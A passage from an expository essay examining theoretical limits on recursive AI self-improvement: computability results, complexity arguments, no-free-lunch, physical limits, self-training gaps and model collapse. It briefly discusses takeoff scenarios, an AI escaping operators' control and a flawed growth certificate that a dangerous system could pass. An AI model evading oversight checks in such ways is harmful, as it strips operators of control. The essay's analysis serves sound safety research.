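Legg's other main result is that any consistent formal system able to express claims about what predictors can learn has a limit, m, on what it can prove about them. If n is above m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and print the predictor it was about. That program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number n, so its complexity grows like log n, but the predictor it prints would have complexity of at least about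 n. For large n this is a contradiction. Legg estimates m at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system, which is only 125 typed characters.

A program that requires proof, like the Gödel machine, could therefore never adopt such a predictor by proving that it is that powerful. Legg infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. AI research is already mainly experimental, though for more ordinary reasons.

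### Programs with no fastest version

If self-improvement has to reduce running time, it matters whether every problem has a fastest program. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems do not. According to Blum's speedup theorem, for any speed-up, however large, there is a yes-or-no problem that can always be solved faster by that much. Given any program that solves the problem, another program achieves that speed-up on all but finitely many inputs. If the speed-up cuts the running time to its logarithm, for example, then where one program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a second takes 1,000 and a third takes about 10.

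Blum's speed-up theorem does not guarantee endless self-improvement. On any single input, the chain of speed-ups must stop, since no program takes fewer than one step. The inputs without a speed-up therefore accumulate along the chain, and a new program may be faster only on inputs too large for anyone to use. Blum later proved that, for large enough speed-ups, no program can reliably find the faster version when given the slower one, so a self-improving machine has no general way to find these better programs, even though they exist. The theorem also concerns artificial problems that Blum built specifically to allow such speed-ups.

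Many ordinary problems can't have endless speed-ups of this kind. When a program can check proposed answers quickly, a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 is slower than the best program by at most a constant factor, so no later improvement on it can gain more than that factor. But the factor can be as large as in the Gödel machine's proof search, about 10³⁰ if the best program is 100 bits long. An improvement of that size would exceed everything achieved in the history of computing, even though a theorist would ignore it as a constant factor.

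### Three speeds of evolution

Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, presented a model of evolving programs in *Proving Darwin* (2012). Each organism is a program that prints a whole number and stops, and that number is its fitness. A mutation is also a program, which takes the organism's code as input and prints new code. Short mutations are more likely than long ones. The new program replaces the old one if it prints a larger number.

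Chaitin measures progress against the "busy beaver" number BB(N), the largest number that any program of up to N bits can print before stopping. BB(N) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. He compares three ways of reaching it: trying programs at random without building on earlier successes, keeping each random mutation that helps, and having an intelligent designer choose the best mutation every time. The table shows roughly how many mutations each takes, leaving out constants.

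| Method | Mutations needed | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2^N | 1 million | 10³⁰ |
| Cumulative evolution | between N² and N³ | 400 to 8,000 | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Best mutation each time | N | 20 | 100 |

Making random changes and keeping the successful ones is much closer to perfect design than to random search. This lends some support to the view that a system can recursively improve itself by trial and error, without understanding itself.

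The model relies on an impossible assumption to get this result. Some mutated programs never stop, and Chaitin weeds them out with an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. The oracle and the random mutations both bring in information from outside, so Mahoney's limit doesn't apply. Chaitin also measures progress in mutations rather than hours. The time needed to run a program that prints BB(N) grows faster than any computable function of N, so the time for each round would grow absurdly fast. In Ord's terms, the model has enormous gains per trip round the loop, but its generation time rises without limit.

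### A model in which self-improvement is efficient

Wenyi Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, keeps the idea of a search that builds on its successes but makes everything in it computable. The model has a finite set of programs, one of which is the target. Each program generates others at random with its own fixed probabilities. If the new program scores better than the current one, it takes over and generates the next.

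A program's score is the expected number of steps the search takes to get from it to the target under these rules. Wang's small example has four programs. One picks each of the four with equal chance, so on its own it would need 4 steps on average to find the target. Another picks the target three times out of four, so it would need 1.33. Recursion lets the search switch to this better program once it comes up, which lowers the first program's average from 4 steps to 2.67.

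Wang then simulated sets of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. Picking at random from the largest set would take about a million steps on average. With self-improvement, the expected number of steps grew only logarithmically with the size of the set, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. All 100 runs on a set of the largest size found the target.

The result proves that efficient search is possible, but only in a very small model. The "programs" are lists of random probabilities and don't compute anything. The set of programs is finite, so improvement ends when the search reaches the target. Most importantly, the search is efficient only because Wang computed all the scores beforehand, which he acknowledges took longer than trying every program to find the best one. A real system would have to estimate the scores, for instance by giving each program design tasks and testing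 the results. Wang leaves open how the search would behave if the scores were biased or noisy. The same question applies to the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates how promising an agent is from tests of its descendants.

### Other obstacles, and a convergence conjecture

Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that no program can intentionally improve itself. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, but modifies itself and then can. The modification could count as part of its method of solution, so it was able to solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. But the argument uses "can solve" both for what a program would eventually do if left to run and for what it can do from now on in a given time. Before it had played a single game, AlphaZero's program could beat Stockfish only in the first sense, since it would first have to run for four hours. Self-improvement changes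 what a system can do in the second sense, so there is no contradiction.

Some of Yampolskiy's other obstacles are analogies. He suggests that a system may be unable to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander had similarly argued that designing a greater-than-human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replies that machine learning and artificial evolution could produce such an intelligence without that knowledge, by a different route from the human one. Yampolskiy also compares the creation of intelligence with a perpetual motion machine, but physics has no conservation law for intelligence as it does for energy.

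In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) imagines applying an optimising compiler to its own code. A compiler is a program that translates other programs into machine code. It might become 20 per cent more efficient the first time and 3 per cent the second, and after a few more rounds the gain would be zero. This kind of feedback dies out because a faster compiler finds the same optimisations sooner but doesn't get better at finding improvements.

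Yampolskiy also conjectures that all self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence will end up with the same software, something like a practical version of AIXI. He argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will reach it by different routes and then shorten their code to gain speed, until each arrives at the shortest program with the maximum intelligence. This is a thought experiment, although he calls it a theorem in a heading. He notes that it could fail if intelligence has no limit, if several programs tie for shortest, or if systems specialise in different environments.

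The step from speed to short code is also doubtful. The shortest chess program searches exhaustively, and programmers make chess programs faster by adding code and stored positions. Even if the conjecture is true, it describes where self-improvement ends, not how long it takes to get there.

### Can one class of machine build a more powerful one?

The most ambitious argument from computability is that of the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who wrote in 2012 that belief in the singularity is "logically brittle". He ranks machines by what they can compute at all, however long it takes. Ordinary computers are at the level of Turing machines. Above them are hypothetical machines that could, for example, solve the halting problem. As Chalmers reports the argument, it runs roughly as follows:

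1. The AI that people build will be at the level of Turing machines.
2. A machine at that level can never create one above it.
3. AI++, or superintelligence, would have to be above it.
4. So no sequence that starts with ordinary AI can reach AI++.

In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), Bringsjord still calls the scenario a mathematical impossibility and says Gödel is on his side.

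Line 2 is true of a program that only exchanges symbols with the world, but Chalmers points out that it may not be true of a machine that can also handle physical objects. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can imitate, an AI could have a device built that uses them. This reply is correct but speculative, because nobody has found such a process.

Bringsjord also argues that humans are above the level of Turing machines, in which case AI could not even match them. Arguments for this usually claim that people can see the truth of statements that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a formal system cannot prove. But people can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a human mind. Chalmers thinks such arguments fail. He adds that if natural processes lift humans above Turing machines, engineers might build AI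 that uses the same processes.

Line 3 is the decisive weakness. If human brains are at the level of Turing machines, so are mouse brains, and a single class covers the whole range from a mouse to Einstein. Chalmers sees no reason to think that humans are near the top of that class. The classification is also too coarse to distinguish abilities that matter, such as speed. A clerk with a rule book, a pencil and unlimited paper can compute anything that a supercomputer can, but might need billions of years to do what the supercomputer does in a minute.

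A successor can therefore be far better without computing anything that was previously impossible in principle. Recent definitions of self-improvement reflect this. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a "recursive gain" when a system helps build a successor that either needs less work for the next improvement of similar size or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Self-improvement is recursive only if such gains continue from one system to the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies a similar idea to a whole research operation, including the training and testing of new models. The outcome depends on how much a more capable AI raises research productivity, how quickly further improvements get harder, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. All three can vary enormously among machines that compute the same functions.

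## Do hard problems and physical limits prevent runaway growth?

Two machines that compute the same functions may need very different amounts of time. Computational complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For some problems, the time grows so steeply that enormous gains in computing power barely help. Critics of the intelligence explosion suspect that designing better minds is one of these problems. Physics also limits how much computing any machine can do.

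### What makes a problem hard

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. There are 181,440 possible trips through 10 cities and about 60 million billion through 20. Cleverer methods avoid checking every trip, but every known method that guarantees the shortest one still takes time that, in the worst case, grows faster than any fixed power of the number of cities. Complexity theorists usually study the worst case, which means the hardest input of each size.

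The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether some round trip through a given set of cities is shorter than, say, 1,000 kilometres. Anyone who has such a trip can prove it by adding up the distances. The problem is also NP-hard, which means that a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no quick method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

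Suppose each added unit of size doubles the work, and a computer can solve problems up to size 100. A computer 1,024 times as powerful can solve problems up to size 110, because ten more units double the work ten times. The table compares this with problems where the work grows more slowly.

| Work grows like | Size within reach now | With 1,000 times the computing | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
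| n | 100 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| n² | 100 | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | 110 | 120 |

If computing power doubles every year, the largest problem within reach in the last row grows by one unit a year. Walsh therefore argues that even exponential improvement cannot overcome computational complexity. He grants that much of the theory is about worst cases and that AI relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But heuristics have limits too, and he expects that even a superhuman intelligence could not find good approximate solutions to some classes of problem.

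Machines very likely can't solve some hard problems, but people can't solve them either. These problems would prevent a takeoff only if AI research depended on solving them.

### Naam's shrinking gains

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction author Ramez Naam applies the argument to AI research. The fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules take work proportional to the square of the problem's size, and he asks what would happen if designing intelligence scaled the same way.

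His figures follow from a simple model in which designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. A team with a combined intelligence of 1 does 4 units of work to build an AI of intelligence 2. The AI works twice as fast as the team, so in the same time it does 8 units and can design a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.83, which is 41 per cent better than itself. In the same time, the new mind does 11.3 units and designs one that is 19 per cent better still. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence never passes 4, twice the level of the first AI.

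In an earlier version of his post, Naam put the successor's intelligence at only 70 per cent of its designer's. The essayist Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such a designer could copy itself instead.

The ceiling at 4 exists only because each machine starts from scratch and has no more time than the original team had. If each machine instead builds on the work already done, intelligence rises by the same amount every year and has no ceiling. More generally, if reaching intelligence N takes N^m units of accumulated work, the growth exponent is 2 − m. Growth is exponential if m = 1, and the percentage growth rate falls over time if m > 1. So Naam's main conclusion still holds after the correction. This model gives no runaway growth if difficulty rises faster than in proportion to intelligence.

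Gwern's stronger objection is that Naam holds resources fixed. If machines acquire computing power in proportion to their intelligence, their rate of work rises as the square of their intelligence, and quadratic difficulty gives exponential growth instead of linear. If computing power rises as any higher power of intelligence, growth becomes infinite in finite time. The model therefore can't settle whether growth would run away until someone has measured both the difficulty of AI research and how fast the resources grow.

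Naam's evidence from the real world is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. This loop helped to sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant. Intel is a good counterexample to the idea that feedback always leads to a takeoff. It is weaker evidence about automated research, because a better processor did not add engineers to Intel's staff, whereas a better AI system could run as many more researchers. (In 2026 Naam estimated the strength of the feedback loop in AI itself.)

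### Hard in theory, solved in practice

The general argument from complexity, as Gwern sets it out, is that intelligent agents mostly face NP-hard problems, which any agent can solve only when they are small. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, so its rewards are only slightly greater and the long-term effects are small. Gwern accepts that this conclusion follows from the premises but disputes nearly all of them.

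Typical cases of a hard problem are often far easier than the worst. Programs have found the shortest trip through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a trip through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Neural networks are an even more relevant example. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any choice of weights makes a network of just three artificial neurons fit a given set of examples. Engineers now train networks with hundreds of billions of weights, because they only need weights that work well.

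There was similar progress on protein folding, which Naam used as an example of a stubbornly hard problem. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. Simplified mathematical versions of the problem are NP-hard, but natural proteins are not worst cases, because evolution favored those that fold reliably.

Some problems stay hard in practice. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only 20 days. Cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases are hard. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key, so a billionfold gain in computing power makes up for only about 30 bits. An AI system might well be no better than people at breaking a sound cipher this way. Gwern answers that intruders rarely need to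 break the cipher, because they can exploit faulty software or steal the key.

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that complexity theory is a sturdier basis than intuitions about intelligence for judging what AI can do. Complexity theory has exact definitions, but hardness is a property of the problem, not the solver. Two agents can face the same exponential difficulty while one works a million times as fast or uses much better heuristics. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson making a similar point, that robots would not need to solve NP problems quickly to defeat humanity, only to have better imperfect heuristics than ours.

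Small advantages can also matter a great deal, especially over repeated contests. Perfect play in chess, generalized to boards of any size, provably takes exponential time, but a program doesn't need perfect play to beat the best humans. Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating was about 2,882, while the program Komodo had about 3,358 in 2016. Gwern calculates that Komodo would win about 94 per cent of games against Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

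These replies defeat the argument that complexity makes an intelligence explosion impossible, because that argument fails if any of its steps fails. They do not show that an explosion would happen. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reaches a similarly limited verdict on Walsh's arguments, calling them "far from conclusive". *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a direct reply to Walsh, reaches conclusions similar to his but considers a singularity more likely.

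### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to threaten the very idea of a generally better problem solver. It concerns a finite set of candidate solutions, each with a score from a finite set of possible scores. A search algorithm tries one candidate at a time, never repeats itself, and knows nothing about the problem except the scores it has seen. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem as follows. For any two such algorithms a and b, any number of tries m up to the number of candidates, any performance measure c and any number k,

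Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Both sums run over every possible function f that assigns scores to candidates. Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores that algorithm a finds in its first m tries, and c turns this list into a single number. The symbol δ equals 1 if that number is k and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the functions on which its algorithm achieves performance k, and the two counts are always equal.

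With four candidates that each score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible functions. Whichever two candidates an algorithm tries, both score 0 on 4 of the functions, and at least one scores 1 on the other 12. Choosing the second candidate based on the first result doesn't help, because among the functions that fit that result, every untried candidate scores 0 as often as 1. If exactly one of a million candidates is the best, every algorithm needs about 500,000 tries on average to find it.

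The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because it assumes that problems are a uniform sample of all possible functions. If real problems were like that, a program that had rewritten itself a thousand times would search no better than one that picked at random. But neither would human engineers, and they design processors that work.

The uniform average gives almost all its weight to functions with no pattern. Fewer than one in 10³⁰ strings of any given length can be compressed by more than 100 bits. By contrast, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that relevant real-world datasets are highly compressible, and that modern neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns.

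The theorem's conditions are also easy to break. For a smaller set of equally likely functions, it holds only if every way of shuffling the scores among the candidates gives another function in the set. Igel and Toussaint show that this fails if the scores of neighbouring candidates can never differ by the largest possible amount. That limit is a mild assumption, and it seems likely to hold in AI research, where a tiny change to a network's weights rarely turns the best result into the worst. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), there is no such theorem for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

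Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that a method has to suit the problems it is used on. He never claimed that real problems are uniformly distributed, but he warns that a non-uniform distribution doesn't by itself justify any particular method. Even testing several methods and choosing the one that does best on fresh data requires an assumption about which problems are likely, because choosing the worst does equally well on average over all problems. A system that selects its successors by testing, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, relies on such an assumption too. Experimental science does as well, so needing the assumption is a weak reason to expect self-improvement to fail.

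### How far away are the physical limits?

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip, does about 9 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second on roughly 1,000 watts, so each operation uses about 10⁻¹³ joules. That is around 40 million times Landauer's limit for one bit. But an ordinary arithmetic operation erases many bits. If it erases a hundred, the chip uses about 400,000 times the minimum energy.

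On this rough estimate, conventional chips could still become several hundred thousand times as efficient before reaching Landauer's limit, though engineers may never get close to it. The limit applies only to erasing information, so computers that avoid erasure could in principle go below it.

In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a limit on computing speed. A system with energy E can do at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of one kilogram counts as energy, the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A kilogram of current AI hardware is more than 30 orders of magnitude slower, even if each arithmetic operation counts as a hundred elementary ones. Nobody will build Lloyd's ideal computer, because it would run at hundreds of millions of degrees.

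The human brain is a more useful guide because it exists. It runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, to support at least 50 million minds of human ability. This figure doesn't depend on any estimate of what future chips can do. Physics therefore can't limit the combined work of a population of machines to just above what one person can do.

Lloyd's limit on computing speed rules out singular growth for a system of finite mass, because each cycle of self-improvement takes at least one operation and so has a minimum duration. But for a one-kilogram system that minimum is about 2 × 10⁻⁵¹ seconds, which is too short to limit growth in practice.

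A ceiling can keep growth finite and still leave almost all of the takeoff unchanged. In the singular column of the earlier table of growth rules, dA/dt = A²/4 and A becomes infinite at year 4. Multiplying the right-hand side by 1 − A/1,000,000 stops growth at a million. At year 3, A is still almost exactly 4, and it passes half a million about 25 minutes after the end of year 4. More generally, Ord notes that a singular curve may fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capabilities before growth levels off.

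Gwern adds that neither Good nor Vinge required intelligence to grow without end, and compares an intelligence explosion to a runaway train, which escapes its operators' control without approaching the speed of light.

### Can limits on power and bandwidth exclude blow-up?

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn physical limits into conditions that the operator of a data centre could check. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint from November 2025. It describes the growth of capability, I, by an inequality:

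dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) · φ(t)

The factor φ(t) limits how fast the hardware can process information at time t. It depends on the tightest of three constraints: usable power (through Landauer's limit), input/output bandwidth, and memory bandwidth. Φ(I) describes how much more improvement a system of capability I gets from the same amount of processing.

The paper's central theorem about physical limits is that I cannot become infinite in finite time if two conditions hold:

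- φ adds up to a finite total over any finite period, which a fixed cap on power or bandwidth guarantees.
- The integral of 1/Φ(I), from the starting level to infinity, is infinite.

The proof is to divide by Φ(I) and integrate, which shows that the integral of 1/Φ up to the present level of I can't exceed the total processing so far. An infinite I would therefore need infinite total processing.

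The condition on the integral is Ord's blow-up condition in reverse, and the theorem's conclusion depends on it. If Φ(I) grows no faster than in proportion to I, a cap on power excludes singular growth. If Φ(I) = I², the theorem does not exclude it, however low the cap. In the model, halving the power would only double the time to infinity. So limits on power and bandwidth exclude blow-up only together with an assumption about how much more a smarter system can get out of the same hardware, and measuring electricity use does not test that assumption.

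Even where the theorem applies, it permits a fast takeoff, since it does not prevent capability from doubling every day.

The theorem is sound because it is a standard result about differential equations, but other parts of the paper contain errors that peer review might have caught. Jafari and colleagues measure capability by how close a system's error comes to the lowest error possible. If a system starts at twice the minimum error, its capability can rise by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Capability cannot become infinite on that scale, so the theorems about infinite capability never apply.

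Another theorem assumes that growth becomes super-exponential only above some threshold, and gives a latest date for the singularity. For a system that starts below the threshold, the formula gives a negative time, which would put the singularity in the past. The theorem also doesn't cover the case where the system never reaches the threshold.

A case study by Jafari and colleagues has a similar problem. In it, capital becomes infinite by a fixed date, but they conclude that capability, I, stays finite if the growth exponent from better algorithms is at most 1. Their own inequality implies the opposite. For example, if dI/dt = I/(T − t), the exponent is exactly 1, but I goes to infinity at time T because the factor 1/(T − t) does.

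The proposed test for singular growth is the most worrying part because it is meant for operators to use. It assumes that the growth exponent is at most 1 and looks for strong evidence against this. In several places, the paper counts a failure to find such evidence towards a certificate that growth is not singular. Noisy data make that failure more likely, so they could help a dangerous system pass. The rest of the certificate relies on a curve for Φ fitted to past measurements, which cannot show how Φ behaves at capability levels that no system has reached.

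## Can a learning system improve by training on its own output?

A machine with unlimited power and bandwidth would still need data to learn from. Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is finite. If a model could produce its own training data, each generation could be used to train the next without human help. However, a theorem in information theory seems to imply that a model can't gain anything from training on its own output.

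### What reprocessing cannot add

The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right nine times out of ten reports the result. The report carries about 0.53 bits about the toss, while a perfectly reliable one would carry 1 bit. If someone who didn't see the coin passes the report on, the new version can't carry more than 0.53 bits, however clever that person is. This is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

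I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A model gets information about the world only from its training data. If a new version trains only on the old version's output, it can lose some of that information but can't gain more. Mahoney's limit on closed programs implies the same for facts about the world.

But the inequality limits what an ideal reader with unlimited computing power could recover, not what a real program can use. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so in information theory anyone who knows the number already has the factors. Yet nobody knows a practical way to factor a suitably chosen 600-digit number on an ordinary computer. A program that takes a month to factor a smaller number and stores the result has gained no information in this sense, but it can now answer a question it couldn't answer before. AlphaZero improved at chess in this way, because the rules already determine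 the best moves in every position.

A checker can direct this computation. A number's factors are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying them, so a model that usually guesses wrong can keep its rare correct guesses and train on those. A proof checker's verdict follows from rules the model may already know, whereas software tests written by engineers or answers from a textbook can add knowledge the model lacks. Experiments add new data about the world, and the inequality doesn't limit what a system can learn from those. The inequality therefore rules out only one kind of self-improvement, which is learning new facts without any outside input.

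### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that self-training can't create information, but argue that it could still help because a model may contain knowledge that it rarely expresses. A language model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. Calculating this probability for a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case. They use the probability as the model's own score for a response, and define sharpening as training the model to produce its highest-scoring responses most of the time.

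One of their methods works like this:

1. The model produces N responses to each of many prompts.
2. For each prompt, a program keeps the response to which the original model gives the highest probability.
3. The model trains on the responses that the program kept.

The number of responses needed depends on coverage, which is how often the original model already produces its own best response. The coverage coefficient is 100 if the model does so 1 per cent of the time on every prompt, and a million if it does so one time in a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of responses needed grows almost in proportion to this coefficient. Their method comes close to this minimum, provided the model can represent the pattern of responses it is meant to copy. A version based on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries unusual responses and learns from their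 scores, can need fewer responses when the set of possible models has additional structure.

Sharpening trains a model to give the answer that was already its most probable before training, so the gains level off as it comes to give that answer every time. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 30 per cent of the time. On one question its errors are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, and on the other it makes the same mistake 40 per cent of the time. Complete sharpening raises its accuracy to 100 per cent on the first question and lowers it to zero on the second, and another round would change neither figure.

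The favourable case seems common in practice. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, each time taking the most probable of 50 responses. This often beat the usual shortcut of choosing the most probable word fragment at each step. Training on the selected responses also improved several models, so a model can learn to produce such responses directly.

### The gap between checking and producing

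Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, let the model judge its answers in other ways too, such as scoring them out of ten. Let J(f) be the average performance of model f on a task. The generation–verification gap is

gap(f) = J(f after filtering by its own judgements) − J(f)

For example, suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time, and approves 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 57 per cent of the kept answers are right and the gap is 17 points. If the model then learns to imitate the kept answers closely, its accuracy rises to about 57 per cent.

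Song and colleagues measured the gap on school and competition mathematics, with 128 answers per question. The smallest models had no positive gap under almost every method of checking, although they got some questions right. For larger models, the relative gap (the gap as a share of the possible improvement) rose steadily with training compute under some methods. Most models gained nothing on tasks that required looking up facts, as one would expect from the data processing inequality.

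When Song and colleagues repeated the process, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, about as quickly in larger models as in smaller ones. The answers also became less varied. In the example above, if the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a second round of filtering removes nothing, because the model has already accepted every mistake that remains after the first.

A better checker can widen the gap again. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with the ability of the checking model and shrank with the ability of the model whose answers it checked. Different methods of checking also caught different mistakes, so combining them helped. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, but a model of any size that has already filtered out every mistake it can recognise will face the same problem.

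*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) follows the two abilities over the course of training. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average uncertainty of the model's responses. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the average uncertainty of the responses that the same model selects as best from several. Training moves the solver towards the verifier. The simplest equations for such a pair are

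dU_s/dt = −a(U_s − U_v)

dU_v/dt = −b(U_s − U_v)

The difference between the two then shrinks at the rate a − b. If a is larger than b, the solver's uncertainty falls by a total of a/(a − b) times the initial difference, and progress levels off. This is twice the initial difference if b is half of a, and ten times if b is nine-tenths of a. The difference lasts only if the model improves at checking at least as fast as it improves at answering. Song and colleagues saw the difference close within a few rounds, which suggests that checking improved more slowly. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of ability, since a model can become confident of a wrong answer.

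### Edits that make later learning harder

An agent that can rewrite its own learning method has a further problem, which *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) calls the utility–learning tension. An edit may improve the agent's performance now but weaken the conditions it needs to learn reliably later. Suppose an agent adds a table of the right answers to every example it has seen. It now scores perfectly on those examples, but the table is useless for new ones.

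Learning theory measures this risk by the capacity of the set of models the agent might choose from. A common measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels has a model in the set that fits it. If the VC dimension is finite, enough examples guarantee a nearly optimal choice, whatever the source of the data, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), such a guarantee survives self-modification only if a single limit on capacity covers every model the agent's edits could reach.

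In a sense, every physical machine meets this condition. A memory of n bits can hold at most 2ⁿ different programs, and a set of that size has a VC dimension of at most n. For a terabyte of memory, n is about 8 trillion, so the guarantee might require trillions of examples. Neural networks often learn well from far fewer, because real data have patterns and the guarantees cover the worst case.

The result shows how an agent could damage its own ability to learn by accepting every edit that brings an immediate benefit, though it does not imply that gains must level off. Testing each edit on fresh data would catch many of the harmful ones, but data is no longer fresh once it has helped to select thousands of edits.

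### Model collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when each generation trains on the output of the last. They called this model collapse. Rare material disappears first. If a word makes up one in a thousand words, a sample of a thousand words has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, a model that copies the sample's frequencies gives the word a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

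The loss can be slow when samples are large. For models that only copy frequencies, the chance that two randomly chosen words differ is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation, where N is the sample size. This chance halves in about 700 generations if N is a thousand, and in about 700 million if N is a billion. Real models can degrade much faster because each one also adds its own errors. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data, which the data processing inequality allows.

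Discarding the old data each time makes the problem worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if the real data stay in the training set and each generation's output is added to them. In a simple statistical model where every generation adds the same amount of data, the nth batch makes up 1/n of the total, and its random errors add about 1/n² to the squared error of the result. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. If each batch replaces the previous one, every generation adds 1 instead, and the sum grows without limit.

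A model can avoid collapse without improving, though. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on the real data. This gives no reason to expect a model to improve by training on its own unfiltered output, even when that output does little harm.

Collapse can also be hard to notice. In experiments from *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), standard validation scores stayed stable at first while the model's predictions became less varied. Reducing the share of synthetic data when this happened limited the damage. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) points out that many theorems are about whether collapse eventually happens, while real training stops after a finite number of rounds. Over six rounds,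 the risk of losing a rare group depended on its distance from the others, even when the noise level was the same.

### Zenil's theorem

The computer scientist Hector Zenil (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, uses model collapse to argue against a singularity. An early version of the paper sets out the theorem. Let P be the true distribution of the data, Q_t the model after t rounds, and α_t the share of the training signal that comes from outside. In each round, the model trains on the mixture

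α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

The next model is the available one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from this mixture. This is a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, and language models in effect minimise it when they learn to predict text. What happens depends on α_t:

- If α_t stays above some fixed positive level, and the model can represent any distribution, the models converge to P. With α_t fixed at 0.1, only about 0.5 per cent of the initial difference is left after 50 rounds.
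- If α_t is zero and each model closely fits a finite sample from the last, the expected entropy, a measure of how varied the output is, falls. Eventually only a few kinds of output remain.
- If α_t approaches zero, the pull towards the true average fades, and training errors make the model's average drift at random.

Zenil concludes that intelligence cannot grow in a closed loop, but this does not follow from falling entropy. Sharpening also lowers entropy, and it often makes a model more accurate. A pocket calculator's answers are correct even though they have no entropy, since it always gives the same answer to the same sum.

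A deeper problem is that the model takes P as the target, so every departure from P counts as an error. If P is the distribution of proofs that people write, a system that wrote much better proofs would count as worse than one that matched P exactly. The theorem describes how well a system imitates its data, so it can't establish whether the system could surpass the people who produced that data.

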